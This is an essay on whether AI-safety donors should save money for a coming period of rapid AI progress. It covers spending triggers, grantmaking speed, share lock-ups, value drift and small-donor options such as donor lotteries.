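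A panel of forecasters can react to several weak signs before any single one is conclusive. A donor might, for example, start spending when the median forecaster gives a 20 per cent chance that AI alone will double a leading company's research speed within a year. That would give more warning than waiting for the doubling itself.

Yudkowsky's essay helps to identify two weaknesses of panels. Most members know only what is public, so they would be as unaware of a secret acceleration as everyone else. Their answers can also depend on how a question is worded. In a survey of AI researchers who had presented at two leading conferences in 2015, the median answer was 121 years among those asked when machines could do every occupation, and 44 years among those asked when machines could do every task. Yudkowsky blamed social pressure. Commenters under his essay suggested instead that the people asked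 about occupations had first answered questions about a series of individual jobs, and each answer pushed the next one later. Narrow questions about the coming year should be less prone to this problem.

Even a well-informed panel may give no warning if progress depends on rare breakthroughs. Another commenter compared such progress to rolling a 20-sided die until a 1 comes up. Before every roll, including the last, the expected wait is 20 more rolls, so even a correct forecast never changes in advance.

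Yudkowsky asked a conference panel of famous researchers to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two offered tentative answers. The question might work better as a regular survey. A forecasting panel could collect such lists every six months and count how many items AI had done anyway. If that number rose sharply, a donor would know that even the experts' most cautious predictions had begun to underestimate AI progress.

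### Releasing the reserve in stages

A donor could release the reserve in stages instead of staking all of it on one signal, with small amounts after early, unreliable signs and larger amounts after late, reliable ones. The table gives one possible plan for a $1 billion reserve.

| Trigger | Money released | Fired by the end of November 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| A leading company reports that AI leads a quarter of its AI research | $100 million | Yes, in September |
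| Outside evaluators estimate that a leading company is progressing at least 1.5 times as fast as before | $200 million | Yes, on METR's central estimate |
| AI mostly writes and mostly reviews half of a leading company's code changes | $300 million | No, and the nearest figure from Google is 11.9 per cent |
| Outside evaluators estimate that AI alone has doubled a leading company's research speed | $400 million | No |

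This donor would have released $300 million and kept $700 million. That is worse than holding everything if the window is years away, and worse than releasing everything if it is already open. But the donor would avoid the worst result in either case, which is useful when nobody can confidently estimate the probability that the window is open. The thresholds in the table were chosen with hindsight, and a donor choosing in January might easily have picked thresholds that were all met or all missed.

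Progress could also speed up so much that the last two triggers fire within weeks of each other. The first $100 million should therefore go towards making the later money easier to use, for example through access agreements with AI companies and well-scored safety problems for agents to work on. The donor could release each amount as a monthly budget instead of a single payment, and stop if later evidence showed that the signal was wrong.

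All of these triggers depend on someone continuing to publish the figures. Companies may want to exaggerate automation to investors and play it down to regulators, so a careful donor would give more weight to figures that outsiders have checked. The donor should also decide in advance what to do if the figures stop. For example, a written rule could release the next part of the reserve if Anthropic stopped publishing its index without explanation as Claude's share approached half, and three months passed without an update.

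## How fast reserved money could be spent well

After a trigger fires, the foundation still has to choose recipients, approve the grants and send the money. Ajeya Cotra's account of Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, shows why this could be slow. A junior staff member would hear of an opportunity through an open call or a personal contact and prepare material to persuade a manager. The manager then had to persuade someone more senior, and so on through two to four layers.

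The usual grantmaking process works for ordinary grants because the person who has studied the project does most of the work and a mistake costs little. For a billion-dollar decision, the people who know the subject don't have the authority to make it, and each layer above them works from a shorter summary. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that nobody would trust a random junior person with a decision that size. She did not know what process should replace the usual one.

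Senior people may also know too little to decide quickly. After Holden Karnofsky, who had run the AI team, left the organisation, the remaining leaders knew less about AI. Cotra wrote them a long memo proposing a different approach to safety grants and hoped they would argue with her about it. Instead they told her, in effect, that they had doubts but she could try it. That is a reasonable way to handle one modest programme, but leaders who can't judge a billion-dollar plan will probably ask for more time.

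*we need unhobbled donors*, a May 2026 post by someone who works on AI safety policy and communications, claims that good projects often wait three to six months for a funding decision. The post argues for faster giving and offers no data for the figure. If the figure is about right, the wait alone would take up a quarter to a half of a twelve-month window.

Rob Wiblin imagined leading the foundation, seeing early signs of an intelligence explosion, and delaying for a long time because he was afraid of spending $10 billion on a false alarm and having nothing left. Cotra agreed that this was plausible. Spending too early is a visible mistake, while a foundation that waits too long can say that the evidence was unclear. Cotra also said that Open Philanthropy had to be much more risk-averse than many of its grantees, because so many projects would struggle for money if it got into trouble.

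### Four examples of giving at different speeds

In late 2022, after the FTX Foundation collapsed, Open Philanthropy put out an emergency call for people who had lost promised grants. Cotra, who had worked there for six years without making a grant, made about 50 in roughly six weeks. She said she couldn't look into any of them in much depth.

The emergency shows that a foundation can borrow researchers who know the field and have them making grants very quickly. But the FTX Foundation had already chosen many of the applicants, so part of the selection was done. Cotra described the process but not how the projects turned out, so her account is good evidence about speed and very little evidence about quality. She also came away wanting a clearer explanation of how each kind of research would help prevent an AI takeover.

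Fast Grants was faster still. The economist Tyler Cowen, the Stripe co-founder Patrick Collison and the scientist Patrick Hsu started it in April 2020 to fund COVID-19 research. The application took about half an hour, and the organisers promised a decision within 48 hours. The programme raised more than $50 million and funded over 260 projects. In a survey the founders published in 2021, 64 per cent of the recipients who replied said the work would not have happened without the grant.

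Recipients have reasons to speak well of a funder, so that figure may be too high. More importantly, most of them already had a laboratory, trained staff and a university to handle the money. Fast Grants paid them to change direction, which takes much less time than starting something new. It was also fairly small, and a donor would need twenty programmes of that size to spend $1 billion.

MacKenzie Scott has shown that donors can give large sums quickly too. In December 2020 she announced that she had given almost $4.2 billion to 384 organisations in four months. Her advisers had started with 6,490 organisations and researched 822 of them more closely. The gifts were unrestricted and averaged about $11 million.

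Carol N uses Scott as her example of why jumping from small to huge giving doesn't work that well, but she gives no evidence. The Center for Effective Philanthropy surveyed recipients of Scott's gifts over three years, and most reported stronger organisations and few of the problems that critics had predicted. These are again the recipients' own reports, but they suggest that an established charity can use a sudden large gift to expand its existing work. At Scott's average of about $11 million per gift, $1 billion would need about 90 recipients, and the AI safety field probably doesn't have that many organisations able to use that much within a few months.

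Cotra's own programme for benchmarks that test AI agents took the opposite approach. From late 2023 to mid-2024 she awarded $25 million, plus $2 million to $3 million for other kinds of evidence about AI's effects. Her call for proposals described a good benchmark and gave good and bad examples, and the application form collected the details she needed to judge each proposal. She repeatedly pushed applicants towards harder, more realistic tasks.

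She was pretty happy with the result, but accepted that a sceptic could say she might have funded twice as much, across ten areas, with far less effort. Several colleagues worked on the programme part-time, but she thought she might have got through the grants faster alone, partly because she was a perfectionist and had not yet worked out her approach well enough for others to follow.

If the programme lasted nine months, it spent about $2.8 million a month. To spend $1 billion in six months at that pace, a foundation would need about sixty such programmes at once, each run by someone who knew the subject as well as Cotra knew hers. A foundation can go faster by giving less thought to each grant, as she did in 2022, or by making much larger grants to organisations it already trusts.

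### Lessons that take real time

In a conversation for Forethought, Will MacAskill worried that his whole case for waiting might fail if scaling up philanthropy depends on learning from the real world, one lesson after another. A funder makes a grant, the recipients do the work, and the results change the funder's next decision. More AI thinking can't tell the funder what a project will achieve before the work is done.

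Suppose a funder takes three months to choose projects, the recipients work for nine, and the funder takes another month to judge the results. One round then takes thirteen months. If AI cuts choosing and judging to a week each, the round still takes about nine and a half months, so a twelve-month window has room for only one round.

The round gets much shorter when AI also does the funded work and a program can score it. In the Anthropic study of automated alignment research, agents worked on each problem for at most 48 hours. A funder buying that kind of work could get through a dozen rounds in a month. So MacAskill's worry matters much less for technical research that a program can score than for a new policy organisation or a medical stockpile.

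This problem is also worse for some of his own aims than for Cotra's, because he wants to fund unusual subjects, such as space governance, where results are slow and hard to measure. His plan leaves more time to learn, but he and Tom Davidson would also have far more money to spend by then.

Carol N recommends practising now, but some of the lessons might not carry over. Five years of learning which researchers to trust may not teach a foundation much about when to trust ten thousand copies of an AI system. Practising with AI labour would help more.

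### When AI can do research but not grantmaking

The most optimistic reply to MacAskill's worry is that AI will automate the foundation as well as its grantees. Cotra calls this the easy case. AI systems would already be doing the work of junior staff, so the foundation's leaders would know from experience how useful the systems were and would find it easier to commit the money. The foundation's AI team might have the equivalent of 1,000 people, up from 45 when she spoke in 2025.

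She worried more about uneven progress, with AI becoming extremely good at mathematics, technical safety research and some kinds of manufacturing but staying poor at grantmaking, partly because its training data contains few examples of grantmaking. It would still sometimes make horrible mistakes. In software, people can set up checks to catch these, but at the foundation human staff would have to find them. The leaders wouldn't feel that crunch time had arrived, because their own jobs would have hardly changed, even though the right decision would be to spend heavily on a few kinds of research.

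Results from 2026 look a little like this. AI agents that tried to write conference papers did all the engineering but were bad at choosing which ideas to pursue, and choosing what to pursue is most of a grantmaker's job.

In the uneven case, 45 people would each have to commit about $22 million in six months, or around $850,000 a week, on top of their normal grants. Manifund reported that Coefficient Giving expected to donate $1 billion in 2026. Spending a further $1 billion from reserves in six months would triple the foundation's pace.

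Foundations would probably cope best by making fewer, larger funding decisions. A foundation could choose five or six well-defined problems, pay human experts to design the tests, and buy more AI labour for whichever problems show measurable progress. One such purchase could be as large as a hundred ordinary grants. The drawback is that money would go to the problems that are easiest to score, and the important parts of AI safety may be hard to score.

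### Shares, lock-ups and recipients

Donors may have to wait before they can use their wealth for grants. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that Anthropic's shares started trading at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, but that many employees can't sell or give away most of theirs until spring 2027. The ban on giving also stops them from moving those shares into a charitable account in the meantime. If crunch time had begun on the day of the listing, they couldn't have used those shares for its first several months.

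A donor can get around some of this. *we need unhobbled donors* suggests that employees borrow against their future giving. It also suggests swaps, in which one donor gives to AI safety now and another promises to support the first donor's other causes later. Both depend on the shares keeping their value, and the lender or the other donor will want some protection in case they don't.

Donor-advised funds help once the shares can be transferred. América TeVé's *El debut bursátil récord de Anthropic impulsa una ola filantrópica* says that Anthropic matches its employees' gifts of shares and works with fund providers such as Daffy, whose chief executive expects this younger generation to give faster. However, these funds usually pay only registered charities, so a donor who wanted to buy AI labour would first need a charity willing to sign the contract with the AI company.

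The funder then has to do due diligence, which means confirming that the recipient legally exists, keeps proper accounts, can manage the sum and has no serious conflict of interest. An AI safety organisation may also refuse the money. According to *we need unhobbled donors*, METR cannot take money from the OpenAI Foundation, because an evaluator needs to be independent of the companies it evaluates. A donor whose reserve came from an AI company's shares should find out early which organisations would accept it.

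Even a willing recipient may not be able to use much more money. Hughes-Smith (2026), in *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy?*, calls this the absorption problem and reports that Nick Allardice, who runs the charity GiveDirectly, is worried about the coming flood of AI money. A charity with twenty staff can buy more computing time in a day, but it still needs people to decide what to run and to read the results. Donors who act on the same public signal will send their money to the same few charities in the same weeks.

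### Preparing to spend

Most of these delays come from work that a foundation could do beforehand. It could keep a list of organisations that have passed due diligence, check it once a year, and ask each one what it would do with five or ten times its current budget. It could then make small grants to find out which answers to believe.

The foundation could sign conditional grants with the best of these organisations, committing it to pay a fixed sum if a named event happens. The recipients could then plan, find reviewers and agree terms with AI companies before receiving any money. A plan written in 2026 may be outdated by 2029, so each agreement should expire after about a year unless both sides renew it.

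Delegating authority would reduce the layers of approval. A board could vote in advance that, once the trigger has fired, two named officers may jointly commit up to $25 million to any one project and must report to the board every week. The board would accept some bad grants in return for speed, but it would have decided beforehand, while it was calm, how much to risk. *we need unhobbled donors* also recommends regranting, which spreads the decisions among more people.

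A foundation should rehearse all of this. Staff could receive a made-up signal without notice and have two weeks to commit a real $5 million, while someone records how many days each step takes. The FTX emergency was an unplanned rehearsal. *How to actually give money away*, an April 2026 guide on the EA Forum, similarly tells donors that the default is to delay and that they should make giving a recurring event. It also strongly advises against hiring too many staff.

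A foundation can also raise its spending on AI labour each year, so that the last jump is smaller. Cotra said that any plan that requires a large company to change abruptly faces big headwinds, and the same seems true of a foundation. If a foundation spent $10 million on AI labour this year and tripled the amount annually, it would spend $270 million in the fourth year. Reaching $1 billion from there would take less than a fourfold increase, in a kind of spending that the staff already understood, compared with a hundredfold increase from $10 million.

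### Keeping the money on its purpose

A donor may also stop wanting to spend the reserve on its original purpose. If a donor's aims had a 10 per cent chance of changing permanently each year, the chance that the money would still be going where the donor first intended after five years would be about 59 per cent. Nobody has measured the true rate, but Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told KSL that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

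Value drift happens to institutions as well as individuals, and a foundation can become a rather different organisation while keeping its name and money. Open Philanthropy once planned to publish its reasons for turning applicants down, but dropped the idea. By 2023 everyone who had worked on its technical AI safety grants had left, some of them for the FTX Foundation. Cotra saw good reasons for many of the changes, since critics were looking for embarrassing material and secrecy helps in politics.

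MacAskill and Davidson discussed irrevocably giving the money to an independent foundation with a written constitution. Donors already differ widely in how firmly they bind themselves. América TeVé reports that Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, the couple behind Coefficient Giving, moved their stake in Anthropic to an undisclosed nonprofit so that they would not profit from it personally. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, but a pledge binds them much less firmly than a transfer would.

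Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund has much more freedom. The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* explains that the company will wholly own the fund, which is not a nonprofit foundation. The fund therefore has no minimum yearly payout and doesn't have to file public tax returns, and the company controls its decisions. This would let the fund spend quickly in an emergency, but it wouldn't stop the company from changing its mind.

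A binding transfer also has drawbacks. The people who draft its terms have to describe crunch time before they have seen it. A foundation's constitution written in 2020 might well have allowed grants only to human researchers, or barred payments to the AI companies the foundation worried about, and either rule would now prevent it from buying AI labour. The donor also can't take the money back for purposes that a charity may not fund, such as election campaigns. And the new trustees can delay just as easily as the old ones.

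The new body's constitution should probably fix its purpose and leave its methods open. It could require the trustees to pay out whatever remains by a set date, so that the reserve doesn't become a permanent endowment. The donor could also transfer the money in stages to see how the first trustees behave. Over five years, the 5 per cent payout rule would force an American private foundation to give away more than a fifth of a reserve that wasn't growing, and that money could pay for preparation.

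### Six months with $1 billion

The table compares two imaginary foundations, each with $1 billion in cash when the trigger fires. The figures are guesses, though the first foundation's three-month wait matches the low end of the delays that *we need unhobbled donors* describes.

| Month | Without preparation | Committed | With preparation | Committed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staff and board argue about whether the signal is real | $0 | Officers release the conditional grants and buy AI labour | $200 million |
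| 2 | Board agrees to spend and designs an approval process | $0 | More organisations on the checked list receive money | $200 million |
| 3 | Current grantees get more money and an open call goes out | $50 million | Extra money goes to projects with good early results | $150 million |
| 4 | First new applications reach senior staff | $100 million | Officers start funding projects that nobody had foreseen | $150 million |
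| 5 | Foundation signs its first large contracts for AI labour | $150 million | Officers stop the weakest projects and expand others | $100 million |
| 6 | Approvals get faster with practice | $200 million | Spending slows as good projects run short | $100 million |
| Total | | $500 million | | $900 million |

These totals overstate what both foundations achieve, because a grant in month six pays for work done later. Suppose each month's money goes out at the end of the month and pays for three months of steady work. By the end of month six, the unprepared foundation has paid for about $167 million of completed work and the prepared one for about $683 million.

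If the window closes at that point, the difference could decide whether saving was worthwhile. In the earlier break-even example, the money tripled, the donor had a 60 per cent chance of noticing the window, and any money left unspent was worthless. A saved dollar is then worth as much as 0.30 dollars given today if 17 per cent of the reserve is spent in time, and 1.23 dollars if 68 per cent is.

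Preparing for three years at $20 million a year would cost $60 million, which could have grown to at most $180 million if the money tripled. Preparation would add about $517 million of completed work if the foundation noticed the window, or about $310 million on average given the 40 per cent chance that it didn't. The pilot grants would also do some good themselves.

A longer window makes speed less important. If the window lasted twelve months and the unprepared foundation kept committing up to $200 million a month, it would commit the last of its money in month nine and pay for the full $1 billion of work by month twelve. Its grants would still be worse on average, because it would be choosing most of its recipients for the first time. It could also lose those extra months if the money were in shares that it wasn't yet allowed to sell.

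## Reserves held by individual and small donors

In a conversation whose video Forethought's *Follow our research* lists as *Should Large Donors Save for the Intelligence Explosion?*, Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson made a case for large donors to wait, but they thought it was much weaker for small donors. The difference must come from what a small sum can do now and what it can't do later, because investment returns and crowding out affect both groups. An AI share grows by the same percentage whatever the donor's wealth, and crowding out lowers the value of every late dollar.

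### What a small sum can do now, and later

A large donor who tried to give away $10 billion this year would soon run out of good projects to fund. Someone with $50,000 can give all of it to one good project, so a shortage of good projects is not a reason for them to hold money back.

However, larger donors may already have funded the best projects, leaving small donors with those just below their bar. If larger donors divide their money sensibly between now and later, the next dollar does about the same good in either period, so it hardly matters when a small donor gives. Timing matters more if larger donors divide it badly. If most of them followed MacAskill's advice and gave only 5 per cent by the end of 2029, many good projects would lack funding, and small donors would do better to give immediately. If newly rich donors instead rushed to give in 2027 and funded weaker projects as a result,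 small donors would do better to wait.

In crunch time, a small donor would also have little access or bargaining power. A foundation might negotiate guaranteed access to an AI company's best model, but no company would negotiate that over $50,000, so the small donor would have to buy what is sold to everyone, at the public price. At the costs in Anthropic's study of automated alignment research, $50,000 would pay for about 52 searches, each with five agents working for 48 hours. If prices rose tenfold, it would pay for five. Somebody also has to set up the problem and read the results, and that work doesn't shrink much with the budget.

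### Advantages of acting alone

People giving their own money can decide in an evening because they have no committee to persuade. That is useful when a researcher has run out of money and a foundation will take months to answer. For example, $20,000 would pay someone $5,000 a month for four months. *we need unhobbled donors* argues that individuals should give before the coming wave of charitable money, which it predicts will arrive slowly and unevenly, and should seed projects that the largest funders won't fund. The post expresses confidence that donors should give earlier, but much less confidence about how much earlier.

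Being able to give quickly helps in any year, so it is a reason to hold a reserve for crunch time only if the donor will know where to send the money. A donor who already knows a dozen researchers may hear of an urgent need before any foundation does, and giving now is a good way to get to know researchers.

Individuals can also give to political candidates, which charitable foundations can't do. For the 2026 elections, American law limited each person's direct gifts to $3,500 per candidate per election, so one rich donor could not replace a hundred ordinary ones. Saving doesn't help here, because a donor who skips one election can't give double at the next.

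### Kaufman and Wise

Jeff Kaufman works on an early warning system for engineered pandemics. He and his wife, Julia Wise, had given away about half their income since 2014, but in 2025 they gave 81 per cent. Kaufman reports in *Donations* that they gave $142,484 from an income of $176,400, about $54,000 more than half. The couple took $72,000 out of their ordinary savings that year but still put about $51,600 into retirement accounts.

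Kaufman (2025), in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, pointed out that many Anthropic employees share the outlook of effective altruism and might soon be rich, so people with similar aims would probably do much more good by giving before those employees do. He cited a prediction market that expected the company to list its shares around June 2027, and a possible valuation of $300 billion. Anthropic listed earlier, at five times that valuation, which makes his argument stronger.

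Kaufman (2026), in *Donating 80% While It Still Counts*, added that gifts made now can help set up organisations that will spend the later money well. But his main reason for giving now was that he thinks transformative AI is coming very quickly and this is the time to influence how it goes. He and Wise are therefore giving away their savings rather than building a reserve, and expect to have donated all that remains outside their retirement accounts by 2028. In the comments on the post, he said they had lately been prioritising political donations.

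Kaufman expects personal savings to matter less as AI improves. If AI goes very badly, long-term savings will be mostly useless, and if it goes very well, the world will be so rich that his family won't need them. Savings would make his family's life better only if the world stays financially normal, which he thinks is becoming unlikely. For 2028, he gives a 55 per cent chance that the world has changed substantially, made up of 10 per cent for disaster, 10 per cent for a very good outcome, and 35 per cent for a strange world that is not clearly either. He warns readers not to put much weight on these numbers.

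This argument is weakest for the strange world, where savings might matter a great deal if many people had lost their jobs and governments had done little to help. Kaufman thinks the largest risk of his plan is a bad future short of extinction, but he doubts that moderately higher savings would make much difference in it. That is easier to accept for a family with his finances. If he and Wise paid off their house, they would still have about $1 million, and he estimates that their income, including rent from their tenants, would be roughly $100,000 a year. Their net worth rose 18 per cent after inflation during the year because of the shares in their retirement accounts. They now plan to stop adding to those accounts.

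One reader who commented had far smaller retirement savings than those described in the post, felt slightly anxious after reading it, and wondered whether to focus on saving for retirement instead of trying to donate more. Another had also given heavily a few months earlier and had very little left in liquid assets.

Giving early because richer donors are coming is an old idea. GiveWell (2016), which recommends charities, published on its blog one donor's plan to give two years' worth of donations at once, because some opportunities might get weaker as other donors arrived and were unlikely to get stronger. But for a few weeks after the FTX Foundation collapsed in 2022, a small donor with ready cash could probably have done much more good than usual. That is a reason to keep a little back even when the general argument favours giving early.

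### Personal savings come first

Some people want to hold on to capital because they expect their work to lose its value. If AI does most paid work, wages could fall while shareholders get richer, so it makes sense for them to own more before they lose their salaries. Newstead had only anecdotal evidence, but in *Simon Newstead's quick takes* he wondered whether career worries and a wish to share in the gains from AI were reducing donations when they might be worth most.

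Falling wages make a later dollar more valuable to the person who saved it but not to a charity, so they are a reason to build larger personal savings but little reason to hold a giving reserve. However, people who lose their jobs will have no salary to give from during crunch time, which matters if they expect late gifts to do unusual good. Michael Dickens is already close to that position. He earns little now, and the donor-advised fund he filled after working at a technology start-up may hold most of what he will ever give.

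One commenter on Kaufman's post suggested that people who earn in order to give should aim for "give+save 50% every year", but someone could meet that combined target for decades without giving anything away.

Donors are better off deciding on their personal savings first and keeping them in a separate account from the reserve. Suppose someone has $110,000 outside their retirement accounts and spends $40,000 a year. If they want eighteen months of living costs in case they lose their job, they need $60,000 and have $50,000 left to give. If they think AI will soon automate their occupation, they might want three years of costs, or $120,000. They would then have nothing to put in a reserve, though they could still give from their salary.

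Retirement is harder to plan for. A simple rule is to multiply ordinary retirement saving by the chance that the world will still be financially normal by then. Someone who put that chance at 60 per cent would save 60 per cent as much, and if they did reach a normal retirement, they would have 40 per cent less to live on than planned.

### Alone, in a pool or by lottery

A donor can hold a reserve alone, in an ordinary account or in a donor-advised fund. The fund protects against value drift because the donor can't take the money back, but it can't support a political candidate or, in most cases, send money directly to an independent researcher.

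An ordinary account can do both, but the donor gets no deduction until they give. American donors who give $10,000 a year may get little or no tax benefit, because their deductions stay below the standard deduction. If they give $50,000 in one year, their deductions will usually exceed it. A reserve held by one person also depends on that person noticing the trigger, and they may be ill or busy that month.

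Pooling lets donors cover fixed costs that would be too large for any one of them. If 200 people each contribute $50,000, the pool has $10 million. If checking recipients, negotiating with an AI company and hiring someone to read the results costs $300,000, that is 3 per cent of the pool but six times each member's contribution. The pool could also apply for early access to new models as an organisation. However, its members lose much of their ability to act quickly and have to trust whoever runs it.

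*Donation guide*, written for people who want to fund AI safety, suggests the AI Risk Mitigation Fund as one way to have experienced grantmakers choose projects. An ordinary gift to a fund normally lets its managers decide when to spend it. A donor who wants the money held for later should ask for the fund's policy in writing, including what triggers spending and what happens if the trigger hasn't occurred by a set date. Ajeya Cotra discussed a reserve for a large foundation's own grantmaking, not one that would hold small donors' money.

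The guide also mentions donor lotteries, in which people pool their money and a random draw decides who directs all of it. Each person's chance of winning matches their share of the pool. If twenty people put in $50,000 each, everyone has a 5 per cent chance of directing $1 million, so on average each still directs $50,000. The lottery saves research time. If choosing well takes 100 hours, twenty separate donors would spend 2,000 hours in total, while a lottery winner would spend 100.

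The winner of a donor lottery could afford some expert advice with $1 million, although $1 million is a small sum to an AI company. The organisers should hold the draw well before crunch time to give the winner time to prepare. The other nineteen donors lose their say over whether to save the money, and the winner may well spend it at once.

### A donor with $50,000

For a large donor, the break-even condition applies only to the next dollar saved. For a donor with $50,000, the same result holds for nearly the whole sum, so the condition favors either giving almost everything or saving almost everything. The main exception is a few thousand dollars kept for emergencies like the FTX collapse. If a donor has a 30 per cent chance of finding a use five times as good as an ordinary grant, each dollar kept for it is worth about $1.50 given today. A small donor will hear of only a few such cases,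 so the emergency reserve should stay small.

The table shows how three beliefs would change the split. All the inputs are guesses.

| Belief | Growth of money | Share spent in the window | Good per dollar in the window | Good per dollar left over | Value of a saved dollar | Give now | Hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window by 2028, after the new donors arrive | 1.5 times | 50% | 0.3 | 0 | 0.23 | $45,000 | $5,000 |
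| Window around 2030, with useful AI labour on public sale | 2 times | 50% | 2 | 0 | 2.00 | $15,000 | $35,000 |
| No distinct window | 1.4 times | None | None | 0.6 | 0.84 | $30,000 | $20,000 |

Someone who expects the crunch time by 2028 should give nearly everything now and keep $5,000 for emergencies. Investments would have little time to grow, and new donors would fund most of what the saved money could.

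Holding $35,000 makes sense for a donor who expects a later window and useful AI labour. Their money doubles and they expect to spend half of it in time, so each dollar saved provides an expected dollar of spending in the window. Saving is therefore better if AI labour bought at public prices does more good per dollar than an ordinary grant today. The donor still gives $15,000 now, because they will need to know people who can put AI labour to use.

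A person who expects no distinct crunch time loses little by waiting, so they could give $30,000 now and the other $20,000 over the next two years, using what they learn from the early gifts. The $20,000 is ordinary delayed giving and needs no trigger for spending it.

Most people will be unsure which of these is right. If they think the other two are equally likely, and that a gift today does the same good in all three cases, saving is better only if they give the 2030 window more than about a 32 per cent chance. It also takes little effort to check again in mid-2027, after many Anthropic employees have become free to sell or donate their shares. If the projects they know are still short of money, they have a good reason to give more of the $35,000 then.
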